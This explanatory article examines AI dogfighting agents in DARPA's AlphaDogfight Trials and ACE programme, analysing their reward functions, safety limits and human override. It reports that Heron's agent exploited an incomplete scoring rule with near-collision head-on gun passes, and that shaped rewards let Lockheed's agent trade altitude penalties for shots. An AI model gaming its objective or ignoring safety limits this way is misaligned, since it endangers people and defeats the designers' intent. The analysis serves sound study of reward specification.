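# What public records of AI air combat agents reveal about their objectives and human override

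## How an air combat agent is trained, limited and interrupted

An air combat agent is a computer program that flies a fighter aircraft against another aircraft. It chooses the control inputs (stick, rudder, throttle) or, in some designs, the manoeuvres that an ordinary autopilot then carries out. Earlier programs mostly followed rules that experts wrote by hand. From about 2019, several teams instead trained programs by trial and error in simulation, and some of these programs have since flown real jets. Nobody writes a trained agent's tactics by hand, so to understand why it flies as it does, we need to know what number it learned to maximise and what limits its makers set. To judge how safe it is to fly with, we also need to know who or what can take the controls away from it.

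The American work began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) dates the kickoff to 30 September 2019 and the final to 18–20 August 2020, when an agent from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5 to 0. The trials led into a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), whose agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. According to DARPA's programme page, *ACE*, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, and the demonstrations continued in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, testing extended to the Swedish Gripen E and to uncrewed American aircraft.

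### The geometry of a dogfight

A fighter's gun points forward, so the pilot aims it by pointing the whole aircraft. This explains most of what happens in a dogfight, which is combat within visual range (WVR). Each pilot tries to point their aircraft's nose at the other aircraft while staying out of the space in front of the other's nose. Fights beyond visual range (BVR), where sensors and missiles decide the outcome, have a different geometry.

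The Naval Air Training Command's *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), a textbook for student jet pilots, distinguishes three ways of pointing the nose. Pointing ahead of the opponent (lead pursuit) shortens the distance quickly, and an attacker must do it to hit a crossing target with the gun because the bullets take time to arrive. Pointing straight at the opponent is called pure pursuit, and pointing behind (lag pursuit) lets the attacker hold or open the distance. An attacker with too much closure (the rate at which the distance shrinks) flies through the defender's path, which pilots call an overshoot. An overshoot far behind the defender does little harm, but within about 2,000 feet the defender can reverse the turn at once, and the attacker may then slide past the defender's wingtips and end up in front, as the target.

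The best position for an attacker is behind the defender, where the attacker can shoot and the defender cannot. Both aircraft are also flying in roughly the same direction, so closure is low and the attacker has time to aim. Navy instructors describe a control zone, a cone from 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind the defender, and teach that a defender cannot dislodge an attacker who arrives there with range, angle and closure under control.

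Fights that start on even terms usually begin with a merge, when the two aircraft pass close by each other. Just before the merge, both noses point at the opponent, either side can shoot, and the aircraft approach at the sum of their speeds. Two jets flying at 400 knots each approach at about 1,350 feet per second, so they go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 feet apart in less than two seconds. In that time, a human pilot has to aim, fire and avoid a collision. A program that adjusts the controls fifty times a second can make about ninety corrections, which helps explain why head-on gun attacks suit such programs better than they suit people.

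### One engagement as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number in return, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect a higher total. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lockheed Martin's entry used it. At every step the agent received an observation, which consisted of its own position, velocity, attitude, fuel, thrust and remaining health, and its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health. It responded with an action, which set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulation ran fifty steps per second for up to 300 seconds, so one engagement could take up to 15,000 decisions. The simulation also returned a reward, which in this contest grew with the damage the agent did. The policy, which is kept after training,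 is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, and here it was a set of neural networks.

Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give the standard formal statement. There is a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that fixes how probable each next state is, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy that gives the highest expected value of

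Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t. Any notion of good flying has to enter through R and T. If the simulation attaches no cost to a near miss, the agent has no reason to avoid one, however obvious the danger would be to a pilot.

Rewarding only hits makes training difficult because hits are rare. To score in AlphaDogfight, an agent had to bring its opponent into a cone two degrees wide ahead of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet (the weapons engagement zone, or WEZ). Even at the right distance, an agent pointing its nose in a random direction would have the opponent in that cone roughly once in 13,000 tries. An untrained agent flies more or less at random and, as Pope and colleagues point out, may never receive a reward to learn from. Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per step, a common value, a hit ten seconds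 away is worth less than one percent of a hit now, so the turn that made the hit possible gets almost no credit.

Lockheed Martin's team dealt with this by reward shaping, which means adding terms that reward progress before any hit occurs. These terms are a designer's guess about good flying, and the agent maximises them. DeMay and colleagues, who built practice opponents for the organisers, warn that shaping easily rewards behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game", and that it can shut out better strategies the designer did not think of. For instance, a term that rewards closeness also rewards near collisions unless another term offsets it.

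The Johns Hopkins team preferred a curriculum, a series of easier tasks that gradually approach the real fight, and combined it with self-play. In self-play, the newest version of an agent fights stored copies of its predecessors. Once it wins often enough, the system adds a copy of it to the pool and training continues. The team's system used Elo ratings, as in chess, to match opponents. It picked strong ones more often than weak ones but kept some variety so that the agent did not specialise against a single style. No human pilot takes part, so the training includes none of the habits of people who practise together and expect to land afterwards.

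AlphaDogfight agents also had exact information about the opponent at all times, which no real sensor provides. DeMay and colleagues count this among the contest's unrealistic features. It is one source of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how an agent behaves in simulation and in an aircraft.

### Rules for practice fights

Human pilots practise air combat under training rules, which are peacetime rules meant to prevent accidents. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) allows fighters to manoeuvre without special restrictions only above 5,000 feet over the ground. Below that height, pilots may not roll or make exaggerated vertical manoeuvres, and a defender must generally stay level or climb. The minimum height for fighters in an engagement is 300 feet over land and 1,000 feet over water, or higher if the pilot's own minimum or the local range requires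 it. Opponents must normally stay at least 500 feet apart (pilots call this distance the bubble), or 1,000 feet at night or in bad weather.

In practice fights between fighters, Air Force pilots must break off any gun attack from within 45 degrees of the target's nose when they are inside 9,000 feet. Aircraft guns are useful only at a fraction of that distance, so the rule effectively bans frontal gun attacks.

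A knock-it-off call ends the whole exercise. The U.S. Air Force prescribes it when a dangerous situation develops, an unexpected aircraft enters the area and endangers the mission, an aircraft malfunctions, a pilot loses track of what is going on, or the scenario has served its purpose. Every participant acknowledges by call sign, stops manoeuvring, moves to a safe altitude and waits for spoken clearance before starting again. In Navy training, anyone in the fight may make the call. A milder call, "terminate", stops one engagement within a larger exercise, including when a pilot strays inside the minimum distance without real danger.

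These training rules are not tactical advice. The Naval Air Training Command tells students that the rules grew out of serious and sometimes tragic mistakes, but also warns them that in a real war, keeping 500 feet away in a head-on pass could put them directly in front of an enemy's weapons. An agent that breaks a training rule in simulation has not necessarily made a tactical error, and quite possibly its makers never included the rule.

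### Where a limit can sit

A pilot learns the 500-foot rule from a briefing, but someone has to build it into an agent's training or operation. There are four ways to do this: through the reward, the rules of the simulation, separate software on the aircraft, or a person who can interrupt the agent with a switch.

A penalty in the reward subtracts something whenever the agent comes too close. This can teach the agent to stay clear well in advance, which is valuable, but the agent can still gain from a breach. Suppose a win adds 100 to the reward and a breach subtracts 20. Any breach that raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points then increases the expected reward, and the agent may well learn to do this. A much larger penalty can produce an agent that hardly fights. Gorton and colleagues describe methods that keep aims such as safety and fuel use as separate rewards instead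 of one sum, though somebody still has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The penalty also shapes the agent's behavior only during training. In flight, the trained policy runs without it, including in situations that never came up in the simulator.

A simulator can enforce a rule absolutely, but outside it only the agent's learned behavior remains. AlphaDogfight set a hard deck, a minimum altitude that stood in for the ground, at 1,000 feet. An aircraft that went through it lost and the fight ended, so no agent could gain anything by fighting on below it. Such rules can also create incentives. Under the scoring that Pope and colleagues describe, an agent won if its opponent broke the hard deck, so it could legitimately win by driving the other aircraft into the ground. Navy training rules require the attacker to break off before that happens.

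Run-time assurance is separate software that checks the agent's commands in flight and changes or replaces unsafe ones. It works regardless of what the agent has learned, and engineers can keep it simple enough to test thoroughly. Such testing matters in aviation. Pope and colleagues note that current autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems are deterministic and rule-based, which they attribute to a lack of trust in AI. The protection depends on the accuracy of the software's measurements and predictions. A minimum altitude is easier to enforce than a minimum distance from an opponent, because the opponent may turn without warning. Blocking a command also doesn't change the agent's policy, so the agent may keep issuing unsafe commands throughout the fight.

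A person who can disengage the agent guards against situations that the written rules did not anticipate. On the X-62A, a safety pilot can do this, and automatic safety trips also disconnect the agent near monitored limits. When two jets meet head-on at 400 knots each, the gap between them shrinks by 1,350 feet during one second of hesitation, nearly three times the bubble. A pilot can reliably stop an agent that has begun to fly oddly, but cannot be relied on to prevent a collision that develops in the last second. The switch also has to work regardless of what the agent commands, and if the person is on the ground, it depends on a radio link. The U.S. Air Force already plans for that link to fail with remotely piloted aircraft by requiring crewed aircraft to increase their distance as soon as communication breaks down.

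### Kinds of public record

Technical papers are the best evidence of what an agent learned to maximise, since they can give the reward, observations and actions in enough detail for others to check. However, developers write them, and a paper about a simulated agent does not establish what later flew. Official releases are good evidence that a flight took place. DARPA names the aircraft, the base and the years of the ACE dogfights, but gives no reward function or scores. Officials and test pilots can be franker in briefings, particularly about surprises and who held the override, but outsiders can rarely check what they say. A company's account shows what it is willing to claim publicly about something it hopes to sell. Reporters can add witnesses and ask awkward questions, but they often repeat a release, and articles that repeat the same release count as one source.

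Missing scores from an American flight test are harder to interpret, because one would expect them whether the agent flew well or badly. DeMay and colleagues drew on a final report to DARPA marked For Official Use Only. The U.S. Air Force treats training results as controlled information when they concern a weapon system's tactical capabilities or deficiencies, and one office at Air Combat Command decides what tactics and training data may leave the Defense Department.

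## The AlphaDogfight Trials: scoring rules and the winning head-on attacks

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight, before the agency paid to fly one in a real aircraft. It picked eight teams to compete, with no prize money: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the teams ranged from major defence contractors to a firm of four people, and they had less than a year to build their agents.

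The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built and ran the simulation. Both sides flew the same F-16 model in JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft moves in response to its controls.

The laboratory also wrote practice opponents, which DeMay and colleagues describe in order of difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. "Rosie" made small changes of height and speed on a timer. "BUD FSM" recognised the state of the fight and picked a scripted response. Such scripted agents could, for example, slow down sharply when an opponent closed from behind, to make the opponent overshoot. The best practice agent, "AlphaMav0", learned by self-play. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought only the laboratory's agents. They first fought each other in May 2020, in a scrimmage the organisers added when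 the pandemic delayed the final.

### The scoring rule

Pope and colleagues give the rule in full. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was in the weapons engagement zone, 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the agent's nose. With d as the distance in feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

and outside that range it was zero. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, either through damage or because it went below the hard deck at 1,000 feet. If both aircraft survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

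| Distance | Damage per second | Width of the cone | Time to destroy the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1.0 | 17 ft | 1 s |
| 1,000 ft | 0.8 | 35 ft | 1.25 s |
| 2,000 ft | 0.4 | 70 ft | 2.5 s |
| 2,500 ft | 0.2 | 87 ft | 5 s |
| 3,000 ft | 0 | 105 ft | never |

The last column assumes that health starts at 1 and the distance stays constant. Some fights may have been quicker. Pope and colleagues saw some training fights end one step after the first hit, which is hard to reconcile with a starting health of 1.

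The simulation had no trigger, ammunition or bullets. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, Heron's lead developer Benjamin Bell says that data on when to pull the trigger is "really sparse". Because the simulation used a cone instead, the teams did not have to teach their agents when to fire. The cone also made aiming simpler, since an agent could point straight at a crossing target instead of ahead of it. The organisers also chose the cone's size. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also simulates dogfights in JSBSim, uses a zone eight degrees wide and 3.5 kilometres long.

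Now consider a head-on pass under this rule, again with a closing speed of 1,350 feet per second. An agent that keeps its aim from 3,000 feet down to 500 feet does a total damage of

∫ (3000 − d) / 2500 · (1/1350) dd = 1250 / 1350 ≈ 0.93

The head-on pass removes 93 percent of a full-health opponent's health in less than two seconds. At slightly lower speeds, the same pass destroys the opponent. Three quarters of the damage comes in the second half of the approach, inside 1,750 feet, so an agent that breaks off early gives up most of the damage.

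The opponent can do the same damage in return, but the simulator's reward counted only the damage an agent dealt. To train an agent to protect itself, a team had to add reward terms for survival or rely on the fact that a destroyed aircraft can do no more damage.

### The August 2020 final

On the first day of the final event, the teams fought the laboratory's agents, and on the second they fought each other. The top four went on to a knockout on 20 August, with 20 fights per match from neutral starting positions. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4 in the final match. DeMay and colleagues credit Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks.

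Brett Darcey, a vice president of Heron, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that other teams caught up during the pandemic delay while Heron was stuck, and that Heron might have lost if the final had taken place in June or July.

The human opponent, identified only by the call sign "Banger", was a recent graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and fought Heron's agent five times from neutral starts at various altitudes. The agent won all five, and the whole contest took about ten minutes. (Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.) Some later accounts, including Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), give the score against Banger as 15–0. That figure probably counts shots, since a Navy squadron commander writing in The War Zone counted 15 valid gun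 attacks by the agent over the five fights and none by the pilot.

In the first four fights, Banger used close to standard F-16 tactics and was shot down in the early merges. In the fifth, Banger manoeuvred hard out of the agent's plane of turn, survived those merges and took the fight down to the hard deck, where the two aircraft circled at 9 g. This was sensible because, as Bell told Aviation Week, Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had made this problem its main concern before the final, and the agent stayed above the deck and won again.

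The pilot, Banger, had some advantages. He could adapt between fights, while the rules did not let the agents learn during the event, and he did not feel the physical strain of pulling 9 g in a real jet. But the agent had a larger advantage because it received exact information, while Banger had to work it out from a headset display. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme at DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

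### Heron's agent

Heron called its agent Falco. Most public information about it comes from interviews with Darcey and Bell, so it is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check much of it.

Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron trained Falco with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The company had started with soft actor-critic but switched in February or March 2020 after its agents stopped improving. Darcey called the reward "relatively simple" and said it depended on track angle (the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent), distance, and "some other things built off of that". Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that Falco gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and reducing its own risk.

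Heron also trained its agents in a league, where Falco fought 102 others. Bell told Tech Monitor that they had different reward structures, flew in different patterns and used different neural networks. He thought this variety was why Falco could beat opponents it had never met, including a human.

The published figures for the amount of training are inconsistent. Heron cited about four billion steps over five weeks. Darcey said this came to 31 years of flight time and thought each step was 100 milliseconds, but four billion steps of that length come to less than 13 years. Aviation Week's "billions of dogfights" cannot be right either, because 31 years is enough for only about three million full-length fights, and a billion fights in that time would have lasted about one second each.

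Bell told Aviation Today (2020) that Falco also adjusted its controls only about ten times a second, while most competitors seemed to do so fifty times a second. At that rate, it can make only about eighteen adjustments as the aircraft close from 3,000 to 500 feet apart in a head-on pass. Bell considered this a strength because an agent that makes fewer corrections has to choose a path that will keep the opponent in the cone for the next few seconds. In the fights with Lockheed Martin's agent, both aircraft often pointed at each other and both did damage, but Falco won many of these fights because its opponent's nose drifted outside the one-degree limit for fractions of a second.

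Heron did not give the reward formula, the weights or the "other things" in it in any of these interviews. It also did not say whether Falco lost any reward for flying too close to the other aircraft, but if there was such a penalty, it must have been small.

### Where the head-on attacks came from

Falco usually turned towards its opponent immediately, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that some of these passes came within 100 feet of a collision. Darcey said that Heron never told the agent to do this and did not know beforehand that it would.

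His explanation was that as the agents in the league got better at ordinary manoeuvring, they could rarely get behind each other, and many fights ended in draws. Some agents then learned to shoot at the merge, before any manoeuvring began. These agents won more often, so Heron kept them. When Lockheed Martin's agent or Banger avoided the head-on pass, Falco could still get behind them and shoot from there.

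The reward makes the head-on attacks less surprising. A reward for a small track angle and a short distance is high whenever the agent points at a nearby opponent, whichever way the opponent is facing. Designers can also reward an agent for attacking from behind. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), for instance, includes a "tail-chase" term that rewards a good pursuit position behind the opponent, but Darcey did not mention a similar term.

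The laboratory's warning that shaped rewards are prone to encourage unintended behaviour therefore fits Falco fairly well. But I would not attribute the head-on attacks entirely to shaping, because the contest's score made a head-on pass worth up to 93 percent of a kill and did not penalise a near miss. A curriculum would probably not have removed that incentive, and an agent trained on the score alone would also have been rewarded for this attack.

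The simulation left out several rules that human pilots follow. *AFI11-214* (2020), the U.S. Air Force training rules in force at the time, already contained the 500-foot bubble and banned frontal gun attacks. It also required pilots approaching each other head-on to clear to the right where possible, and set a floor for unrestricted manoeuvring five times as high as the contest's hard deck. Javorsek said that both aircraft, including Banger's, were "violating routinely" the limits on distance and gun angle.

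The bubble alone would have ruled out Falco's tactic. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at 400 knots each, and one turns away at 9 g while the other holds its course. The turning jet needs about 1.9 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, so it must start turning while they are still 2,500 feet apart. By then it has done only 4 percent of the damage available in the pass. If it keeps aiming until they are 500 feet apart, it can move about 20 feet sideways before they meet.

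The hard deck was also an artificial limit, and early agents broke it all the time. But breaking it lost the fight, so Heron trained Falco to avoid it, and by August Falco stayed above it even at 9 g with an instructor pilot trying to lure it through. There is no obvious reason Heron could not have trained Falco to keep its distance too, if the contest had required it.

### An exploit or a good tactic

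Falco arguably exploited an incomplete specification. The organisers wanted to know whether a program could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, but Falco got most of its kills before much manoeuvring took place. The simulation left out physical risks as well as etiquette. Pope and colleagues list damage and the hard deck as the ways to lose, but not collision. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose their own engine, a risk Falco could ignore. The simulation also gave Falco bullets that arrived instantly and perfect knowledge of the target's position. Together, these conditions make the tactic look like a product of the simulator.

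Some pilots saw the head-on gun shot as a sound tactic that only peacetime rules forbid. The Navy commander in The War Zone wrote that the goal at the merge is always to take the first shot. Pilots do not use the frontal gun shot partly because they may not train for it and partly because they would probably miss, since the commander put the window at around three seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports Banger as saying that training rules shape how people fly and that the agent exploited this. Banger also told Aviation Week that in a real war he would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy". Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, treats the shot as an example of a wider military advantage of machines, whose precision allows tactics that people cannot use. He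 also warns that such agents are often brittle and can fail after small changes in the rules.

The second view seems right about the training rules but is much weaker on the physics. War involves collisions, debris and bullets that take time to reach their target, and a simulation that omits them makes a head-on gun attack look better than it is. We cannot tell from the trials how much better, since nobody ran the same fights with these effects included.

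There is also the matter of how much the attacker minds dying. Bell told Sandboxx News that if Falco saw a 51 percent chance of a kill going into a neutral merge, it would take it. This follows directly from giving equal weight to both sides' losses. If a kill is worth W, being shot down costs L, and declining the pass is worth nothing, an agent gains on average by attacking whenever its chance of winning is above

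L / (W + L)

The threshold is 50 percent if W and L are equal, and 91 percent if losing one's own aircraft and pilot is ten times as bad as a kill is good. Falco's threshold might be reasonable for a cheap uncrewed aircraft but would be appalling for a crewed jet. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to give more weight to its own safety, which might make pilots more comfortable with it, but added that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective.

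### Human control

Nobody needed an override in these trials because there was no real aircraft to crash, and the simulation ended each fight automatically when time ran out or one side lost. Darcey said that Falco had "no way of accepting any input from a human or from anyone". The trials therefore provide no evidence about how a person might take control from such an agent during a fight, or how the agent would behave if someone tried.

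Darcey expected trouble if Falco had to fly alongside people. In a fight of two against two, Falco might fly as if its human wingman would join the head-on passes, and it would respond badly when the wingman sensibly refused. DARPA had not settled the human's role. In his March 2021 slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) listed "where the human sits on the loop" as debatable, and listed as not debatable that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an adversary who had it. When ACE moved to real aircraft, its teams had to add safety rules that the contest had left out.

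## Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent: a reward function published in full

Lockheed Martin, which came second in the tournament, published the equations for its agent's reward, whereas Heron described its own agent's reward only loosely, in interviews. Pope and colleagues print each term of the reward for Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers), list what its networks observed, and score thirteen versions of the agent. Readers can therefore calculate how much reward a manoeuvre earned in training and compare that with how the agent flew.

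*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) tabulates 22 studies and lists public code for only six. PHANG-MAN is not among them. Outsiders can check the printed equations against each other, but not against the program that Lockheed Martin ran. This matters because two of the equations cannot be right as printed.

### Three policies and a selector

PHANG-MAN consisted of four neural networks, three of which could each fly a whole fight alone. The Control Zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The Aggressive Shooter took the shots that did the most damage, even when they left it open to a counter-attack. The Conservative Shooter tried to keep the opponent in its gun zone at any distance, even if the damage came slowly. Whichever policy was active set the controls 50 times a second.

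Ten times a second, the fourth network, the policy selector, selected which of the other three would fly the aircraft. In a head-on pass with both aircraft at 400 knots, they would close about 135 feet between selections.

The team trained all four networks with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method in which each network learns to maximise its reward plus a bonus for varied actions, which keeps it exploring. The three flying policies took up to a month to reach their best performance. The team then froze them and trained the selector, which took up to a week. Each training run used a cloud machine with 64 processors and eight graphics processors, and the flight simulation limited the training speed.

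All four networks used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision. The flying policies made 50 decisions a second, so a reward lost half its value with every 1.4 seconds of delay. The selector made 10 decisions a second, so a reward took about seven seconds to lose half its value. This difference, which Pope and colleagues do not highlight, may help explain why the selector did at least as well as the best single policy against every opponent, and much better against many. The selector could give real weight to a turn that would produce a shot five seconds later, which the flying policies mostly could not do.

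The simulation tracked each aircraft's remaining health, but the team left this out of the networks' inputs, so PHANG-MAN could not distinguish an undamaged opponent from one that was nearly destroyed. The networks also had no input for human commands. Only the selector, itself a trained network with its own reward, could take control away from the policy flying the aircraft.

Pierron and Lahire describe the resulting behaviour as interpretable. It was interpretable in the sense that an observer could log which policy was flying at any moment, as the team's own plots do. But each of these policies had 12,288 hidden neurons, and the log shows only that the Aggressive Shooter was flying, not why it made a particular turn.

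### The reward terms

The reward depends heavily on two angles. The track angle is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, which is zero when the agent points straight at the opponent and 180 degrees when the opponent is directly behind. The adverse angle is the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, which is zero when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when the agent is directly in front. Pope and colleagues divide both by 180, so they run from 0 to 1. On that scale, θ is the track angle and φ is the adverse angle. The distance d and height h are in feet, and the closure rate v is in feet per second.

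Most of the terms also use the logistic function:

S(x, α, x₀) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))

This works as a soft switch. Its value is close to 0 when x is well below the midpoint x₀, one half at the midpoint, and close to 1 well above it. The growth rate α sets how sharply it changes. For example, S(h, 1/20, 1300) rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as the aircraft climbs from about 1,210 to 1,390 feet.

| Term | Equation as printed | Intended behaviour |
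|---|---|---|
| Relative position | (θ − 2) · S(φ, 18, ½) − θ + 1 | Get behind the opponent and point at it |
| Track angle | −θ^λ | Point at the opponent from anywhere |
| Adverse angle | −φ | Stay behind the opponent |
| Closure | (v / 500) · [1 − S(φ, 18, ½)] · S(d, 1/500, 2900) | Close in from behind when far away |
| Gunsnap (blue) | Γ_B(d) · [1 − S(θ, 100000, 1/180)] | Hit the opponent |
| Gunsnap (red) | −Γ_R(d) · S(φ, 800, 178/180) | Stay out of the opponent's line of fire |
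| Altitude | −4 · [1 − S(h, 1/20, 1300)] | Stay well above the hard deck |
| Too close | −2 · [1 − S(φ, 18, ½)] · S(d, 1/50, 800) | Do not overshoot when chasing |

Blue is the agent and red is its opponent. The two gun terms each contain a range factor, Γ, which switches them on and off with distance:

Γ_B(d) = β_B · S(d, 1/50, 1000) below 1,950 feet, and β_B · [1 − S(d, 1/50, 2900)] from there on

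Γ_R(d) = β_R · S(d, 1/35, 400) below 2,250 feet, and β_R · [1 − S(d, 1/200, 4100)] from there on

The factor β sets how much a hit counts. For the Control Zone policy and the Conservative Shooter, β_B is 3 and β_R is −3 at every distance. For the selector they are 5 and −5. For the Aggressive Shooter they vary with distance:

β_B(d) = 2 · [(2900 − d) / 1900 + 1] between 1,000 and 2,900 feet, and 2 elsewhere

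β_R(d) = −2 · [(4100 − d) / 3700 + 1] between 400 and 4,100 feet, and −2 elsewhere

Each network learned from a different sum of these terms. The Control Zone policy's reward combined the relative position, closure, altitude and too-close terms with both gun terms. The two shooters' rewards combined track angle, altitude and both gun terms. The selector's reward used the same four terms as the shooters' rewards, with its own weights. The adverse-angle term appears only in the selectors of earlier versions.

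The exponent λ was 1 for the selector and 4/9 for the shooters. The lower value makes the last few degrees of aim count for more. When a shooter improves its aim from ten degrees off to one degree off, the track-angle term rises by 0.18, compared with 0.05 if λ were 1.

The team also exaggerated the threat from the opponent's gun in the reward function. The red gun term covers about two degrees and extends to about 4,100 feet, compared with the contest's limits of one degree and 3,000 feet.

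Fighter pilots advised on the Control Zone reward. Experts, including a former pilot and an Air Force officer, then watched playbacks of the trained policies, and the team adjusted the reward functions until the flying looked right. The equations therefore partly reflect these people's judgment of good flying.

### Two equations with the wrong sign

The red gun term is meant to penalise the agent for being in the opponent's line of fire. But the equation starts with a minus sign and β_R is also negative, so the two cancel. As a result, a Control Zone policy that flies in front of the opponent's gun at 2,000 feet receives a reward of 3 per step.

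The distance switch in the too-close term is reversed, because S(d, 1/50, 800) approaches 1 as the distance grows. As printed, the term subtracts 2 from the agent's reward when it is 2,000 feet behind its opponent, but almost nothing when it is 500 feet behind. Replacing S with 1 − S would fix this.

Two cases show how much damage these errors would do. In both, the Control Zone policy is 2,000 feet from the opponent with no closure. In the first, it is directly behind the opponent with a gun solution (the aim and distance needed for a hit). In the second, it is directly in front, flying away and under fire.

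| Situation | Relative position | Own gun | Opponent's gun | Too close | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind and firing, as printed | +1 | +3 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| In front and under fire, as printed | −1 | 0 | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| Behind and firing, as described | +1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| In front and under fire, as described | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −4 |

The printed equations would give a policy no incentive to shoot rather than be shot. PHANG-MAN won most of its fights, so it seems almost certain that the sign errors are in the write-up and not in the program.

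*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an earlier conference paper on the same agent, supports the same reading. It calls the red gun term a penalty and says that the too-close term penalises the agent for violating a minimum distance. But it gives no equations for the individual terms, so it doesn't establish what the code contained. The equations with the wrong signs come from the manuscript that *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* accepted. The journal may have corrected them in the typeset article, so the criticism applies only to the manuscript.

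Pope and colleagues also describe the closure term in ways that do not fit its equation. They define closure rate as the rate of change of distance, which is negative when two aircraft approach each other, but the term makes sense only if approaching counts as positive. They also say the term penalises the agent for letting an opponent close in from behind. The equation cannot do this, because its middle factor is practically zero whenever the agent is in front.

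Anyone rebuilding PHANG-MAN from the manuscript therefore has to use its prose to correct the equations. The rest of this section uses the signs described in the prose.

### Why the shooters attacked from the front

The Control Zone policy differs from the shooters most in the relative-position term of its reward. When the agent points straight at its opponent, this term is +1 if the agent is behind the opponent, 0 if it is off to the side, and −1 if the two are head-on. Anywhere well forward of the opponent's wings, the term stays at about −1 whichever way the agent points, so the agent can improve it only by getting out from in front.

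The shooters' reward instead used the track-angle term, which is at its maximum of 0 in all three positions. A shooter could raise its reward fastest by turning its nose towards the opponent from wherever it was, and the gun term then added about 3 per step from any side. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters did learn to attack from all directions, including head-on.

Only the red gun term discouraged a shooter from attacking from the front, and it applied only in a narrow cone ahead of the opponent's nose. If both aircraft had a gun solution at 2,000 feet, a penalty of 3 cancelled the Conservative Shooter's reward of 3. If the opponent's aim was three degrees off, the penalty was almost zero and the agent kept the full reward.

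The relative-position term did not forbid head-on attacks either. With the opponent's nose a few degrees off, the Control Zone policy still earned +2 per step for a frontal hit, compared with +4 for a hit from behind. The term reduced the reward for frontal attacks, and training probably discouraged them further. The Control Zone policy started half its practice fights from random positions, while the shooters started all of theirs with one aircraft already in the other's gun zone.

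No term penalised closeness in a head-on pass, so PHANG-MAN had no equivalent of the 500-foot bubble. The too-close term, even with its sign corrected, applies only when the agent is behind the opponent. Neither the shooters nor the selector had this term, so it mattered only while the selector was using the Control Zone policy.

### The altitude penalty as a price

The altitude term shows how a penalty in the reward differs from a limit. It is nearly zero at 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 feet and close to −4 from 1,200 feet down, so the agent was penalized for flying low a few hundred feet before it reached the hard deck at 1,000 feet.

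Now suppose the Aggressive Shooter is at a height of 1,300 feet and has a gun solution on an opponent 1,200 feet away. Its gun term is

2 · [(2900 − 1200) / 1900 + 1] · S(1200, 1/50, 1000) = 3.79 × 0.98 ≈ +3.7

The altitude term subtracts 2, and the track-angle term at most another 0.1. The agent still gains about 1.6 per step, or about 80 for a full second of fire. It therefore has an incentive to enter the penalised zone for the shot and stay there as long as the shot lasts. At this distance, the penalties outweigh the reward for the shot only below about 1,250 feet.

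The selector's reward was even more permissive. Its gun term was 4.9 at the same distance, and its altitude term could subtract at most 4, so a step with a gun solution earned a net positive reward at any altitude down to the hard deck.

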